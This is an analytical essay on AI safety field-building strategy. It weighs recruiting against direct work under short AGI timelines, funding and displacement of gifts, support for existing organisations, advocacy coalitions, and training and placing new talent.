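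Much of this apparently strong support for recruitment comes from two inputs. The growth rate is high for a movement that will eventually run out of likely members, and the probability curve for AGI dates starts at zero and stays low for the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that any real weight on those years would mean more crunching at the start, and the example group's short-timeline weights put 25% on a single year.

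In the model, the heaviest crunching also starts after the most likely date for AGI, because waiting looks better as long as capacity grows faster than the odds of AGI fall. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this very counterintuitive and wondered whether it was a reductio of the model. At the least, it means AGI could easily arrive while most of the capacity is unused.

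The recommended spending rates are unreliable as exact numbers. Cook chose the roughly 40 inputs himself and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes a different model, in which the funder also values having money left at the end. That model recommends spending about 3% a year once the median date is within a few decades. Saved resources can also disappear. Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the movement's wealth included $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks.

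### What shrinks the multiplier

Diminishing returns weaken the worked example more than they might seem to. The average of +0.925 treats a person-year as equally valuable on every horizon. Suppose instead that Cotton-Barratt is right about logarithmic returns and that the total work done by everyone is proportional to the length of the horizon. A person-year then has five times as much leverage on a one-year horizon as on a five-year one, and the average becomes:

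25% × (−1) + 35% × 0.5/3 + 40% × 2.5/5 = +0.008

Recruiting is now no better than direct work, but counting the work people have already done weakens this result. If that work equals three more years at the present rate and is still relevant, the average rises to about +0.37. Rapid growth in the field lowers the figure again, because long horizons then receive even more work. With the wide weights, recruiting is still better by about 0.4 under the harsher assumption.

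The formula also leaves out mentors' time. According to 80,000 Hours, two field-building organisations estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. The whole field had just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. The newcomers will need supervision, and experienced staff are already scarce. If each of the two recruits in the worked example takes three months of an equally productive mentor's time, the group needs an extra half-year of work to break even, and the break-even horizon rises from 2.5 years to 3. Adding recruits also helps less than before, because each one needs another three months of mentoring. Even with unlimited recruits, the break-even horizon could not fall below two years.

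Some recruits may also make things worse, which would make q negative for them. One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to interest people in the dangers of AI, and that capacity building has probably done more harm than good if those companies are counted among its results. Others replied that the results must then also include the movement that has warned about AI for years. Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm but thinks the benefits have probably been much larger. A small group can't settle that dispute, but it can ask what its graduates are likely to do next.

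Because recruits can recruit others, the multiplier once looked enormous. *The haste consideration* (Wage, 2012) suggested that two years spent converting one person into an equally committed altruist may do more good than a lifetime of direct work, and that resources are worth far more the sooner they arrive. The argument relied on exponential growth, but *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years later, reports that the effective altruism movement's growth fell from more than 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% by 2018–2020. Once the ideas have reached most of the people likely to accept them, early recruiting only makes the movement reach its full size sooner.

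On a short horizon, a chain of recruits recruiting others stops being worthwhile before it runs out of people to recruit. In the worked example, the recruits start work after 1.5 years. If they spend their first year recruiting, with the same success, their own recruits start after three years. That loses one useful person-year on a three-year horizon and gains one on a five-year horizon. Averaged over the short-timeline weights, the gain is 0.05 useful person-years. A third round of recruiting would lose useful person-years even on a five-year horizon.

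The same arithmetic answers an old objection to the multiplier argument, that if recruiting always beat direct work, everyone would recruit and nobody would do the work. In *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), Cotton-Barratt treats it as obvious that movement building can't always be better than direct work. With the original inputs, recruiting stops being better than direct work once less than 2.5 years remain, so a group that knew it had five years could recruit for the first 2.5 and then switch to direct work.

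The example group doesn't know how long it has. If it decides each January that it probably has three more years, recruiting will look slightly better than direct work every time, and the group will still be recruiting when time runs out. One safeguard is to reserve a fixed share of staff time for direct work from the start and not revisit that decision every year.

Direct work can also attract recruits. If a year of it attracts a quarter as many as a year of recruiting, then only three-quarters of the recruits in the worked example are extra, and the break-even horizon rises from 2.5 years to about 2.8. Forethought similarly argues that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that could turn to other problems if AI took longer.

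Recruiting others and doing the work yourself can be hard to separate. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, told Bergal that he probably wouldn't have his job if he hadn't once talked to Shlegeris in a hot tub at a retreat. The conversation took Shlegeris away from his research very briefly, but student groups had organised the retreat, and Kaufman also credits a Harvard club and an internship. If everyone involved counted him as a full recruit, the field would appear to have gained several researchers.

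Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that too few people do capacity building, but he would have people who also do direct work do more of it. The example group could try this while losing almost none of its lobbying. The staff member who knows the legislators could take two capable volunteers to each meeting, then let them run one. Within a few months, the group would know whether either volunteer could do the job.

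## Strengthening existing organisations

Helping an organisation that already has trained staff could be the fastest of the four routes, provided the organisation lacks something the example group can supply. The field's shortages have changed a lot in the past year because money has arrived much faster than people.

### The people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 620 people worked full-time at 68 technical research organisations and 489 at 45 organisations doing other work. Of those 489, 223 worked on governance (including 50 at the European AI Office, a regulator), 161 on research and 79 on advocacy. Advocates made up about 7% of the whole field. Another version of the analysis gives totals of 604 and 500.

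The author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and readers soon found problems. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 staff, thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Others thought the total was too low, since many academics work on AI safety outside AI safety organisations. The list also omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group founded by a former congressman. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS, puts the group at 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year. Including them would raise the number of advocates by 43%.

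Michael Dickens, who identified 77 organisations in a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, also found advocacy neglected. He cites an estimate of three governance researchers for every governance advocate, and he puts funding for getting safety proposals adopted at less than 10% of funding for research. He names only seven organisations that talk to policymakers about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), and some of them devote one full-time job or less to this work. Fewer still write legislation. Dickens spent three months on the review, has no background in policy, and wrote before most of the new money of 2026 arrived. But even if he missed half the advocates, they would be a small part of the field.

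### The money

The estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million from the main funders in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
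| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |

Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. Staff numbers have grown far more slowly, by about 21% a year in technical work and 30% elsewhere, according to the growth analysis. If staff numbers across the field grew by 30% in 2026, there would still be about two and a half times as much philanthropic money per worker as in 2025.

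According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $352 million to AI safety in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its main constraint is now its staff's time. In September it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Manifund lists grants from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page calls top talent the bottleneck and offers a bounty for referring a successful founder. The example group could refer a founder who goes on to receive several times the group's annual budget.

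Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, is a platform where funders coordinate their giving. Each funder draws a curve for every applicant it likes, showing how much it values each further dollar to that applicant. The funders then take turns giving to the best opportunity left, so those with similar tastes share the cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for the first round, expected it to grant about $20 million (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026). By November the platform's estimate was about $45 million. Applicants answer only four questions, so a small group could help a busy organisation apply in an afternoon.

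Much more money may follow. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The projection also covers every cause, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare.

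For a small donor, this makes an ordinary gift to a well-known organisation less valuable. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, and a $50,000 gift would equal about half a day of that funding. But Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. That favours giving before the new donors can sell their shares, but only to an organisation that the large funders haven't reached.

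### What a gift adds

Displacement is the loss of effect when a contribution replaces money or labour that would have come from someone else. Suppose the example group gives an evaluator $50,000, a sixth of its annual budget, to pay for a new test. If the evaluator's main funder would otherwise have covered 80% of the cost, the gift adds:

$50,000 × (1 − 0.8) = $10,000

The other $40,000 stays with the funder, who may spend it on something else. If the funder's next-best grant does half as much good per dollar, the gift is worth $10,000 + 0.5 × $40,000, or $30,000. But a short-staffed funder may take a long time to find that next grant. Over one year, the gift is probably worth closer to $10,000.

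The 80% is a guess, though the recipient can improve it by describing what happened the last time it raised money elsewhere. Some funders agree a budget and pay whatever other donors don't, so an outside gift adds almost nothing. Others fix their grant first, so a later gift adds its full amount. A gift can add more than its own amount if it leads somebody else to give. Jaan Tallinn, for example, offered $10 million to the first Lightcone Commons round on condition that other funders put in $10 million.

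Donated labour can displace labour the organisation would have hired in the same way. If the evaluator would have hired a bookkeeper next month anyway, a volunteer bookkeeper adds one month of help, however long the volunteer stays.

Small donors used to have an obvious advantage in making small grants. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of projects seeking money, reports that many small projects fall below the big funders' threshold and that outsiders cannot tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. In the database's first funding round, 33 of 581 applicants shared $1 million. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. The database is therefore a good place for a small donor to start.

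But this advantage is shrinking. BlueDot now offers grants of up to $20,000, with a 15-minute application and an average wait of five days. To add something, a small donor has to know about a need that BlueDot doesn't know about, or pay for something that larger funders find awkward to fund.

One such need is money to keep a project going while it waits for a grant decision. Coefficient Giving promises decisions on its capacity-building grants within three months. If a two-person project would break up before then, $30,000 from the example group could save it. If the pair would have carried on using their savings, the same money would make their lives easier but produce little extra work.

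Independence is harder for a large funder to supply. Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' stock market value, because so much of the expected funding is in their shares. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving says that by default it donates any stake it acquires in an AI company to a malaria charity. Longview Philanthropy found that support from the more than 2,000 individual donors to its Emerging Challenges Fund could help some organisations better show their independence, but it is now closing the fund. If the example group's 40 volunteers gave $100 each, they would raise only $4,000, but the recipient could show that it had 40 local donors with no stake in an AI company.

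People giving their own money can also avoid much of the friction that institutions face over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 partly because of that friction. The example group is a charity, so it can't avoid all of it, but its volunteers can give their own money directly.

### Finding a real gap

An organisation will usually name a need if asked. Oliver Habryka, who created Lightcone Commons, warns in Mowshowitz's post that applicants have reasons to pitch themselves aggressively and that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organisation can use. The example group should therefore ask about recent events as well as future plans.

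The group could start with about ten organisations, such as the evaluators, the groups on Dickens's list that already talk to policymakers, projects in the grantmaking.ai database, and any organisation that has advertised the same job for months. It should check that each one is active, because the MATS contractor found many websites that people had set up in a burst of enthusiasm and then abandoned. It can drop organisations with large new grants from the list for money, but should keep them on the list for other help, since growing quickly creates a lot of work.

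The best person to call is whoever runs daily operations. Six questions would cover most of what the group needs to know:

1. What have you postponed or turned down in the past three months, and what were you missing?
2. How have you tried to get it?
3. Whom else have you asked to pay for it, and when will they answer?
4. Who would supervise our help, and what would that person stop doing?
5. If the help arrived next week, what would be different in two months?
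6. Would you rather have the help or the money it costs us?

A shortage that limits an organisation's work has usually left evidence, such as a vacancy advertised twice or a request declined on a particular date. If the organisation would merely like more help, it tends not to have tried and failed to get it, or to have anyone ready to supervise it. Suppose an evaluator tells the group that it wants volunteers, more contacts in state government and a bookkeeper. It has had no work for its last volunteers since spring and has no state business planned, but its head of research spends every Friday on invoices. A bookkeeper would free a fifth of that person's week, while volunteers would probably take up some of it.

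The sixth question is how much money the evaluator would value as much as an hour of the group's help. An hour of staff time costs the group about $55, at $100,000 a year and 1,800 working hours. If the evaluator would rather have $20 than an hour of help, the group should offer something else. The answer is less useful when the organisation has plenty of money but can't find anyone to hire, because then it may prefer an hour of the right person's time to several hundred dollars.

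Before committing, the group could ask a funder or former employee of the leading candidate the same questions. The whole search might take one staff member two weeks, about 4% of a one-year horizon.

### Money and skilled services

Unrestricted money is the simplest thing to give, and letting the recipient decide how to use it makes sense if its managers know their needs better than a donor does. The money may take effect within days if the organisation has an unpaid bill or a contractor ready to start, but if it has to hire someone, the delay is several months, and much of the benefit is lost when timelines are short. Reserving the gift for a particular project often makes little difference, because the recipient can move its own money out of that project. The most common failure is probably displacing other funding, followed by giving money to an organisation whose main shortage is people.

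Skilled services are hours of work from a professional such as an accountant, event manager, recruiter or employment lawyer. Demand for them should be rising, because fast-growing organisations need contracts, payroll and desks. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity, and BlueDot grew from six people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Skilled services give an organisation's specialists more time, and can start to do so within weeks. Managers and funders told MATS in late 2025 that senior researchers were in short supply. An accountant can't relieve that shortage, but might give one of those researchers an extra day a week.

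Services may also be cheaper for the example group than gifts. The group's $50,000 gift added only $10,000. One employee costs the group $100,000 a year, so five weeks of that employee's time costs about $10,000. If nobody else would have provided the same help, five weeks of useful work could match the gift at a fifth of the price. This fails if the employee lacks the skills the organisation wants, or leaves without explaining the new accounting system to anyone.

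Research on other nonprofits gives some support for this kind of help. *The Impact of Capacity-Building Programs on Nonprofits* (Minzner et al., 2014) reports a randomised evaluation of the Compassion Capital Fund, a US federal programme in which experienced organisations trained and advised smaller ones, many of them religious. At follow-up, the nonprofits that had received help reported greater improvements than the comparison group in areas such as fundraising, leadership and how they ran their programmes.

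Random assignment makes it unlikely that the results arose because better-run nonprofits sought out more advice. But the results rest on the organisations' own reports, and they measure how well an organisation runs, which is only indirectly related to how much good it does. The recipients were also mostly small service providers. Similar advice might help an AI evaluator more if it has excellent researchers and terrible accounts, but better accounts won't matter if it is waiting for a company to grant access to a model.

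### Volunteers and tools

If each of the example group's 40 volunteers gives two hours a week, they provide 80 hours, nominally the same as two full-time employees. A campaign that is already running can use them within days to phone voters, collect signatures or fill a public hearing. The example group will be much more useful to the campaign if it also briefs the volunteers, answers their questions and notices who has stopped coming, with one staff member as the only contact. This works badly if the campaign pauses for two months, because volunteers with nothing to do stop coming, and the group may then have none left for its own work.

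A tool takes longer to build but can serve several organisations at once. Torchbearer Community, a network of people who campaign on AI risk, built a website called MicroCommit to make it easier for supporters to take action. The network's *Our impact*, in a copy from the end of May 2026, reported more than 1,500 users, 8,500 "requests reviewed" and 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". The 2025 count listed ControlAI, an advocacy group, with ten staff. The partnership makes sense in principle, because ten people can't write to lawmakers on behalf of thousands of constituents.

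All of these figures are Torchbearer's own. If every message came through MicroCommit, the average user sent about 93, but some may have come through ControlAI's own channels. A legislative aide who receives 93 similar messages from one person may treat them as a single opinion, or block the sender. Torchbearer doesn't say how many lawmakers replied or changed their position because of the messages. It also reports dozens of face-to-face meetings with politicians, and one of those could easily matter more than thousands of emails.

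At the reported average, the example group's 40 volunteers would send about 3,700 messages, adding less than 3% to the total. Signing them up would take an evening, whereas building a rival tool would take months and divide the users. The group could probably help more by testing the version that Torchbearer is developing for organisations. Volunteers could report whether the messages reach the right committee and whether anyone answers. This assumes that Torchbearer wants testers and has a programmer free to fix the problems they find.

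### Local presence, coalitions and mergers

National organisations rarely have staff in every state capital. The example group can tell them when a committee meets and which aide writes the briefing, and can find a constituent willing to testify. In return, a legislator hears from a researcher who would otherwise never have visited. This can work within weeks during a legislative session, but could take most of a year when the legislature isn't sitting. Torchbearer has a local group in Wisconsin and is building a network in Massachusetts with seven lawmakers' offices. The usual risk is that the visiting researcher says something that the local group then has to keep explaining for years.

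Members of a coalition lend their names, attend some meetings and agree on a common position. A group can sign a letter in a day, though negotiating the text may take months. Coalitions can also cost very little. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes one, the China AI Safety and Development Association, that has no staff and almost no budget. It brings together existing Chinese institutions to represent the country abroad and advise its government.

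Larger coalitions are harder to redirect. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht describes the alliance that formed to defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. It included trade unions, child safety groups and populists from both parties. He thinks it was very well suited to stopping things, but that most of its members would never accept giving up state laws in exchange for narrow federal rules on AI safety. A three-person group that joins such an alliance gets some influence over its letters but very little say in its strategy.

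A merger puts two groups' staff, money and supporters under one board. It should cut some duplicated costs, such as insurance and accounts, and let isolated staff learn from new colleagues. But two charities need months to agree terms, settle the legal questions and decide who is in charge, so on a one-year horizon they might finish only as the year ended. The example group also owes much of its value to one person's friendships in the state legislature, which the merged organisation would lose if that person disliked the new arrangement.

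Handing over a single programme is easier. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving transferred its funding programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support the work. The example group could do something similar with its planned course by finding students and a room and using BlueDot's existing teaching material. It would lose some control over what the students learn but save most of the six months it had expected to spend on setting up.

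### The case against backing the incumbents

Leicht wrote *The Flood* mainly for employees of AI companies who are about to become rich and want to influence American politics. He warns that they will find only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, nearly all committed to the same strategy. These organisations believe time is on their side, so they try to defeat weak compromises now in the hope of a better law later.

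Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and it almost certainly wouldn't have passed. He is more worried about the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the coalition on something else, and has now seen what may happen to anyone who proposes a compromise.

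Leicht also expects a backlash. If a cause belongs to a few visible organisations with similar supporters, opponents know whom to attack, and they can undo a large spending effort with a fraction of the money. He therefore wants many independent organisations, including some that appeal to conservatives or to supporters of the technology industry, so that one failed strategy or scandal can't discredit them all. He accepts that they will sometimes fight each other.

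Leicht also gives the opposing case. Democrats are likely to lead any regulation of technology, and they can't win without trade unions, child safety groups and public opinion. A single well-funded coalition with the right allies may therefore achieve more than a dozen small groups with different messages. Leicht replies that extra money for the same message soon stops helping. Once an organisation has persuaded a few politicians to adopt its position, the next million dollars mostly buys more expensive election fights.

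Coefficient Giving has a different reason to back proven groups. It wants its strongest grantees to be more ambitious, and their record is some evidence of who will use the money well. Leicht's account of what works in Washington also favours established groups, since he says a new organisation needs senior staff with strong reputations, tested messages and some years of experience. An organisation founded today would have little of this within twelve months, so it would be ready too late to matter on a one-year horizon. Diversity is therefore worth more to someone who expects a long horizon, although a single mistaken strategy would do the most damage on a short one, because there would be no time to recover.

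Leicht's evidence is thin, because he relies mostly on one bill that was probably doomed and one season of election spending. But nobody has shown that the existing strategy works better than the alternatives he wants.

The objection applies mainly to political work. An evaluator with better accounts produces test results that either party can use, and $50,000 from the example group won't noticeably concentrate power in Washington. In its state capital, however, the group may be the only AI safety organisation that legislators meet. If it only repeats the national coalition's position, a state senator who wants mandatory testing but would prefer one federal standard has no organisation to consult that shares that view. The group could keep its own view on that question, or introduce the senator to an organisation that disagrees with the coalition.

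## Building a talent pipeline

Building a talent pipeline involves attracting, selecting and training people, finding them jobs and bringing them up to speed. Large programmes already do the early steps on a scale the example group can't match, and they produce more junior researchers than the field's senior staff can supervise. A small group will probably add most by finding experienced people for the posts that employers struggle to fill.

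### Attracting people

Many people want to work on AI safety. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that more than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 research fellowship. Most of these applicants want to do technical research. The empirical research track was chosen by 1,683 of them and policy and strategy by 445, though each person could choose several tracks.

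The main evidence on what draws people into the field is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, which Bergal describes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. It asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

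These percentages probably overstate the funder's influence. Coefficient Giving found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity building, so people who owed their careers to such organisations were more likely to take part. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. Bergal points out both problems, and her team tries to correct for some such biases when it uses the data.

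Everyone in the survey already worked in the field or seemed likely to, so no correction to the results can show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a university group attracts 100 curious students, 20 of whom would have gone into AI safety without it. If only those 20 enter the field, all of them may later name the group as a top influence, even though it changed nobody's career. To measure the group's effect, someone would have to follow similar students at a university that had no such group. The answers are also dated, since they mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism.

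The individual stories that Bergal collected give a better idea of how people get drawn in. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, says a personal grant settled his worries about money and career stability, and that it helped to know someone had bet on him. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, remembers older students at Harvard who kept pushing him to apply for things. Bergal picked people who had done well, so their stories can't show how often encouragement works. But encouragement takes very little effort, and the example group could offer it to a few people it knows well. Bergal also finds that programmes and events can change careers without being exceptionally good, whereas most people who write articles or make videos shouldn't expect to reach a large audience.

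### Selecting them

MATS offered places to 126 people for summer 2026, or 5.7% of its applicants. Language models screened the applications and scored the remaining candidates' materials, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants.

Applications are a poor guide to performance, so such low rates may not mean that selection is precise. MATS (2026) compared earlier applicants' submissions with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. The missing link between test scores and performance may be partly an artefact, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, who tended to have good test scores.

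*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), written by an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, reports similar evidence. A senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that the two who became the strongest had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

A rejection close to the cutoff is therefore weak evidence of a person's ability. In summer 2026, 678 people reached MATS's last stage and got no offer. Some of them would probably have done as well as the people who got offers, and they have already put work into preparing. The example group could look for such people in its own state, although most will want to do technical research, which it can't supervise.

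The group is unlikely to judge candidates better than MATS does, so it should ask them for a short piece of real work. One AI safety employer found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a less obvious candidate excelled. For a policy post, the trial could be a one-page summary of a bill for a legislator with five minutes to read it.

### Training them

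BlueDot Impact designs each of its courses to take 25 to 40 hours, which a determined person can fit into a week. A MATS fellow spends 10 to 12 weeks on research with a mentor, at a much higher cost. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and a dedicated research manager. The stipend and computing come to $27,000 per fellow, so the example group's annual budget would cover only these two items for 11 fellows.

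MATS set a 7 June application deadline for its autumn 2026 fellowship and scheduled the programme from 28 September to 4 December, so a fellow would finish about six months after applying. Many fellows then stay on for a funded extension. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the extension lasts 6 to 12 months and typically starts about two weeks after the main programme, and MATS recently accepted roughly 80% of applicants for it. Someone who takes the extension finishes 12 to 18 months after first applying to the fellowship.

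Fellows do research throughout, so some useful work comes earlier. But MATS already has mentors, offices and a reputation with employers. The example group has none of these, so a fellowship it founded now would run more slowly.

### Placing them

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. LASR Labs, another research programme, claims 90% for its alumni. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months.

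Thomas-Walters checked the evidence for claims like these at 17 programmes, including all three. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey they based their claims on, and only one gave the full cost per outcome. LASR's 90% figure appeared only in recruitment posts, and BlueDot didn't define an "impactful role" or say how many graduates it had counted.

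None of the 17 had published anything on whether employers could otherwise have hired someone equally good. Programmes usually just ask participants whether they would have entered the field anyway. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are also the most likely to have entered the field without the programme.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that MATS doesn't have to be the only reason they get hired. Speed is a sensible goal if time is short. In an alumni survey from about two years earlier, 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These figures are the alumni's own guesses, and fewer than half of alumni answered the survey that Thomas-Walters examined.

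In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Greater skill improves a person's work, while a stronger CV or a reference may only help them get a job that another good applicant would have taken, though it also saves the employer some searching. The 123 respondents were self-selected, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

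BlueDot has made a rare attempt to estimate how many careers a course changed, using its 2022 alignment course. It found 123 graduates working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. From surveys and the participants' earlier career plans, it estimated that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have been in the field without the course. It thought it had helped the other 85 find good opportunities and have more impact sooner.

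Twenty out of 105 is a counterfactual share of 19%. At that share, the example group's course would need about ten graduates to break even, compared with about four at the 50% assumed earlier. This estimate excludes any benefit from speeding up the other 85.

The same share gives a very rough cost per additional researcher. If MATS's old 80% placement rate still held, each placement would cost about $34,000 in stipends and computing. If only 19% of those placements depended on the programme, each additional researcher would cost nearly $180,000, before housing, staff and mentors' time. MATS and BlueDot's course are very different, so the true share for MATS could easily be half or double that. Even at double the share, an additional researcher would cost the example group more than a quarter of its annual budget.

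Programmes could learn much more by comparing the applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. If the two groups were about equally promising at the time, any later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which is often public. Most cohorts are too small to analyse alone, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

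A commenter who has worked with the training programme ML4Good objected that such a study would miss the people who matter most. In the commenter's rough experience, the top three participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and they are never close to the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has the data to settle this. The example group is much too small for a statistical study, but a year later it could phone the three people it nearly accepted and ask what they are doing.

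### Posts that stay empty

The field mostly trains people for research jobs, which it finds easiest to fill. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that only about 300 people would train for other work in 2026, compared with about 2,000 research fellows. Even programmes for other work lose people to research. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, runs a fellowship for the students who organise them, and most of the fellowship's participants have so far gone on to pursue research.

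The scarcest people in 2026 are those who keep organisations running. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds a shortage of generalists (people who can handle operations, hiring and events), especially senior ones who already understand AI safety. Managers are scarce too, so experienced staff sometimes have to manage others whether or not they are good at it. In policy, some evidence points to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy skills. The field is also short of founders and grantmakers. A comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* relays Julian Hazell's view that grantmakers need to be relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience.

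An evening course can't give anyone six years of experience. Some training programmes are adapting. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and GovAI plans to support careers outside research and policy.

MATS concluded from 23 interviews in late 2025 that organisations hire junior researchers very selectively because senior supervisors are scarce. As AI takes over more of the work, candidates have to be even better to be worth hiring.

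Many experienced professionals have trouble getting hired for vacant AI safety posts. In a recent round of interviews with 18 of them and seven organisation leaders and recruiters, one senior professional described going through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Several found that employers looked for familiar programmes, events and vocabulary, and had trouble assessing careers spent outside the field. Seven of the professionals reached a point where they felt they couldn't keep trying, and five had turned to projects of their own. Separately, a public health official with more than 20 years' experience reported hearing several times that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

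Employers have reasons to be careful. One received 670 applications for a single post, and some applicants couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. Most of the professionals had responded to an earlier article on the subject, so they may have been unusually frustrated. But one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. If posts still remain open for months, some of the shortage must come from how organisations hire.

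This suits the example group better than training does. A state capital is full of budget officers, agency managers and former legislative aides, many of whom already have the experience AI safety employers lack. The group knows some of them personally and can explain to an employer what running a state procurement office involves.

### Student groups on short timelines

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a set of recommendations from early 2025, assumes that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of remote jobs. It therefore advises organisers to give priority to graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a meaningful contribution within two to three years. It also recommends small, selective programmes that use borrowed teaching material, and small gatherings of well-informed people rather than large events.

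Students with technical skills who can't contribute to technical research within three years should consider governance, where there is less existing work to learn. They can practise by answering government requests for comment, ideally with a professor's supervision. Organisers who already do useful research should protect their own time, because organisers have often had the most impactful careers of anyone in these groups.

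One reader thought graduate students were overrated. People with little experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety, and over two years an undergraduate may be the better choice. Another reader regretted much of the time they had spent starting a college club, and had since achieved more through direct work.

The recommendations came with a forecast, adapted from Kokotajlo's, that gave a 38% chance of AI reaching the 99% mark in 2025 or 2026. AI hasn't reached it, and a third-year undergraduate whom a group turned away in January 2025 could already have graduated and started work. However, the same document advises groups to train successors and keep good records, partly because timelines could turn out longer.

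For the example group, the selection rule is more useful than the exact cutoff. The group could ask each candidate what useful work they could be doing a year from now. A policy student at the state university might say she could be working for the committee that handles technology bills. A first-year computer science student may not have an answer yet, and the group could point him to BlueDot's free courses rather than spend its own time on him.

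### Whether recruits can keep up with AI

In a dispute in the comments under Bergal's essay, one commenter guessed that about half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI at research, because AI will improve faster than they do. This commenter expects top-expert-dominating AI in 2028 and would already put less effort into attracting beginners.

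Another commenter replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. They thought the field does the most good by helping others understand the risks and what might reduce them, and by building tools that help countries and companies coordinate. They added that new researchers can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they don't need five years of training to be useful. The first commenter agreed about the five years but thought recruits would still need some minimum knowledge of AI safety, because without it they would only be managing AI agents, which another agent could do.

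The first commenter also argued that weak researchers would struggle to advance even if research weren't the goal, because mentors gain little from working with them, but accepted that this applied much less to policy and communications.

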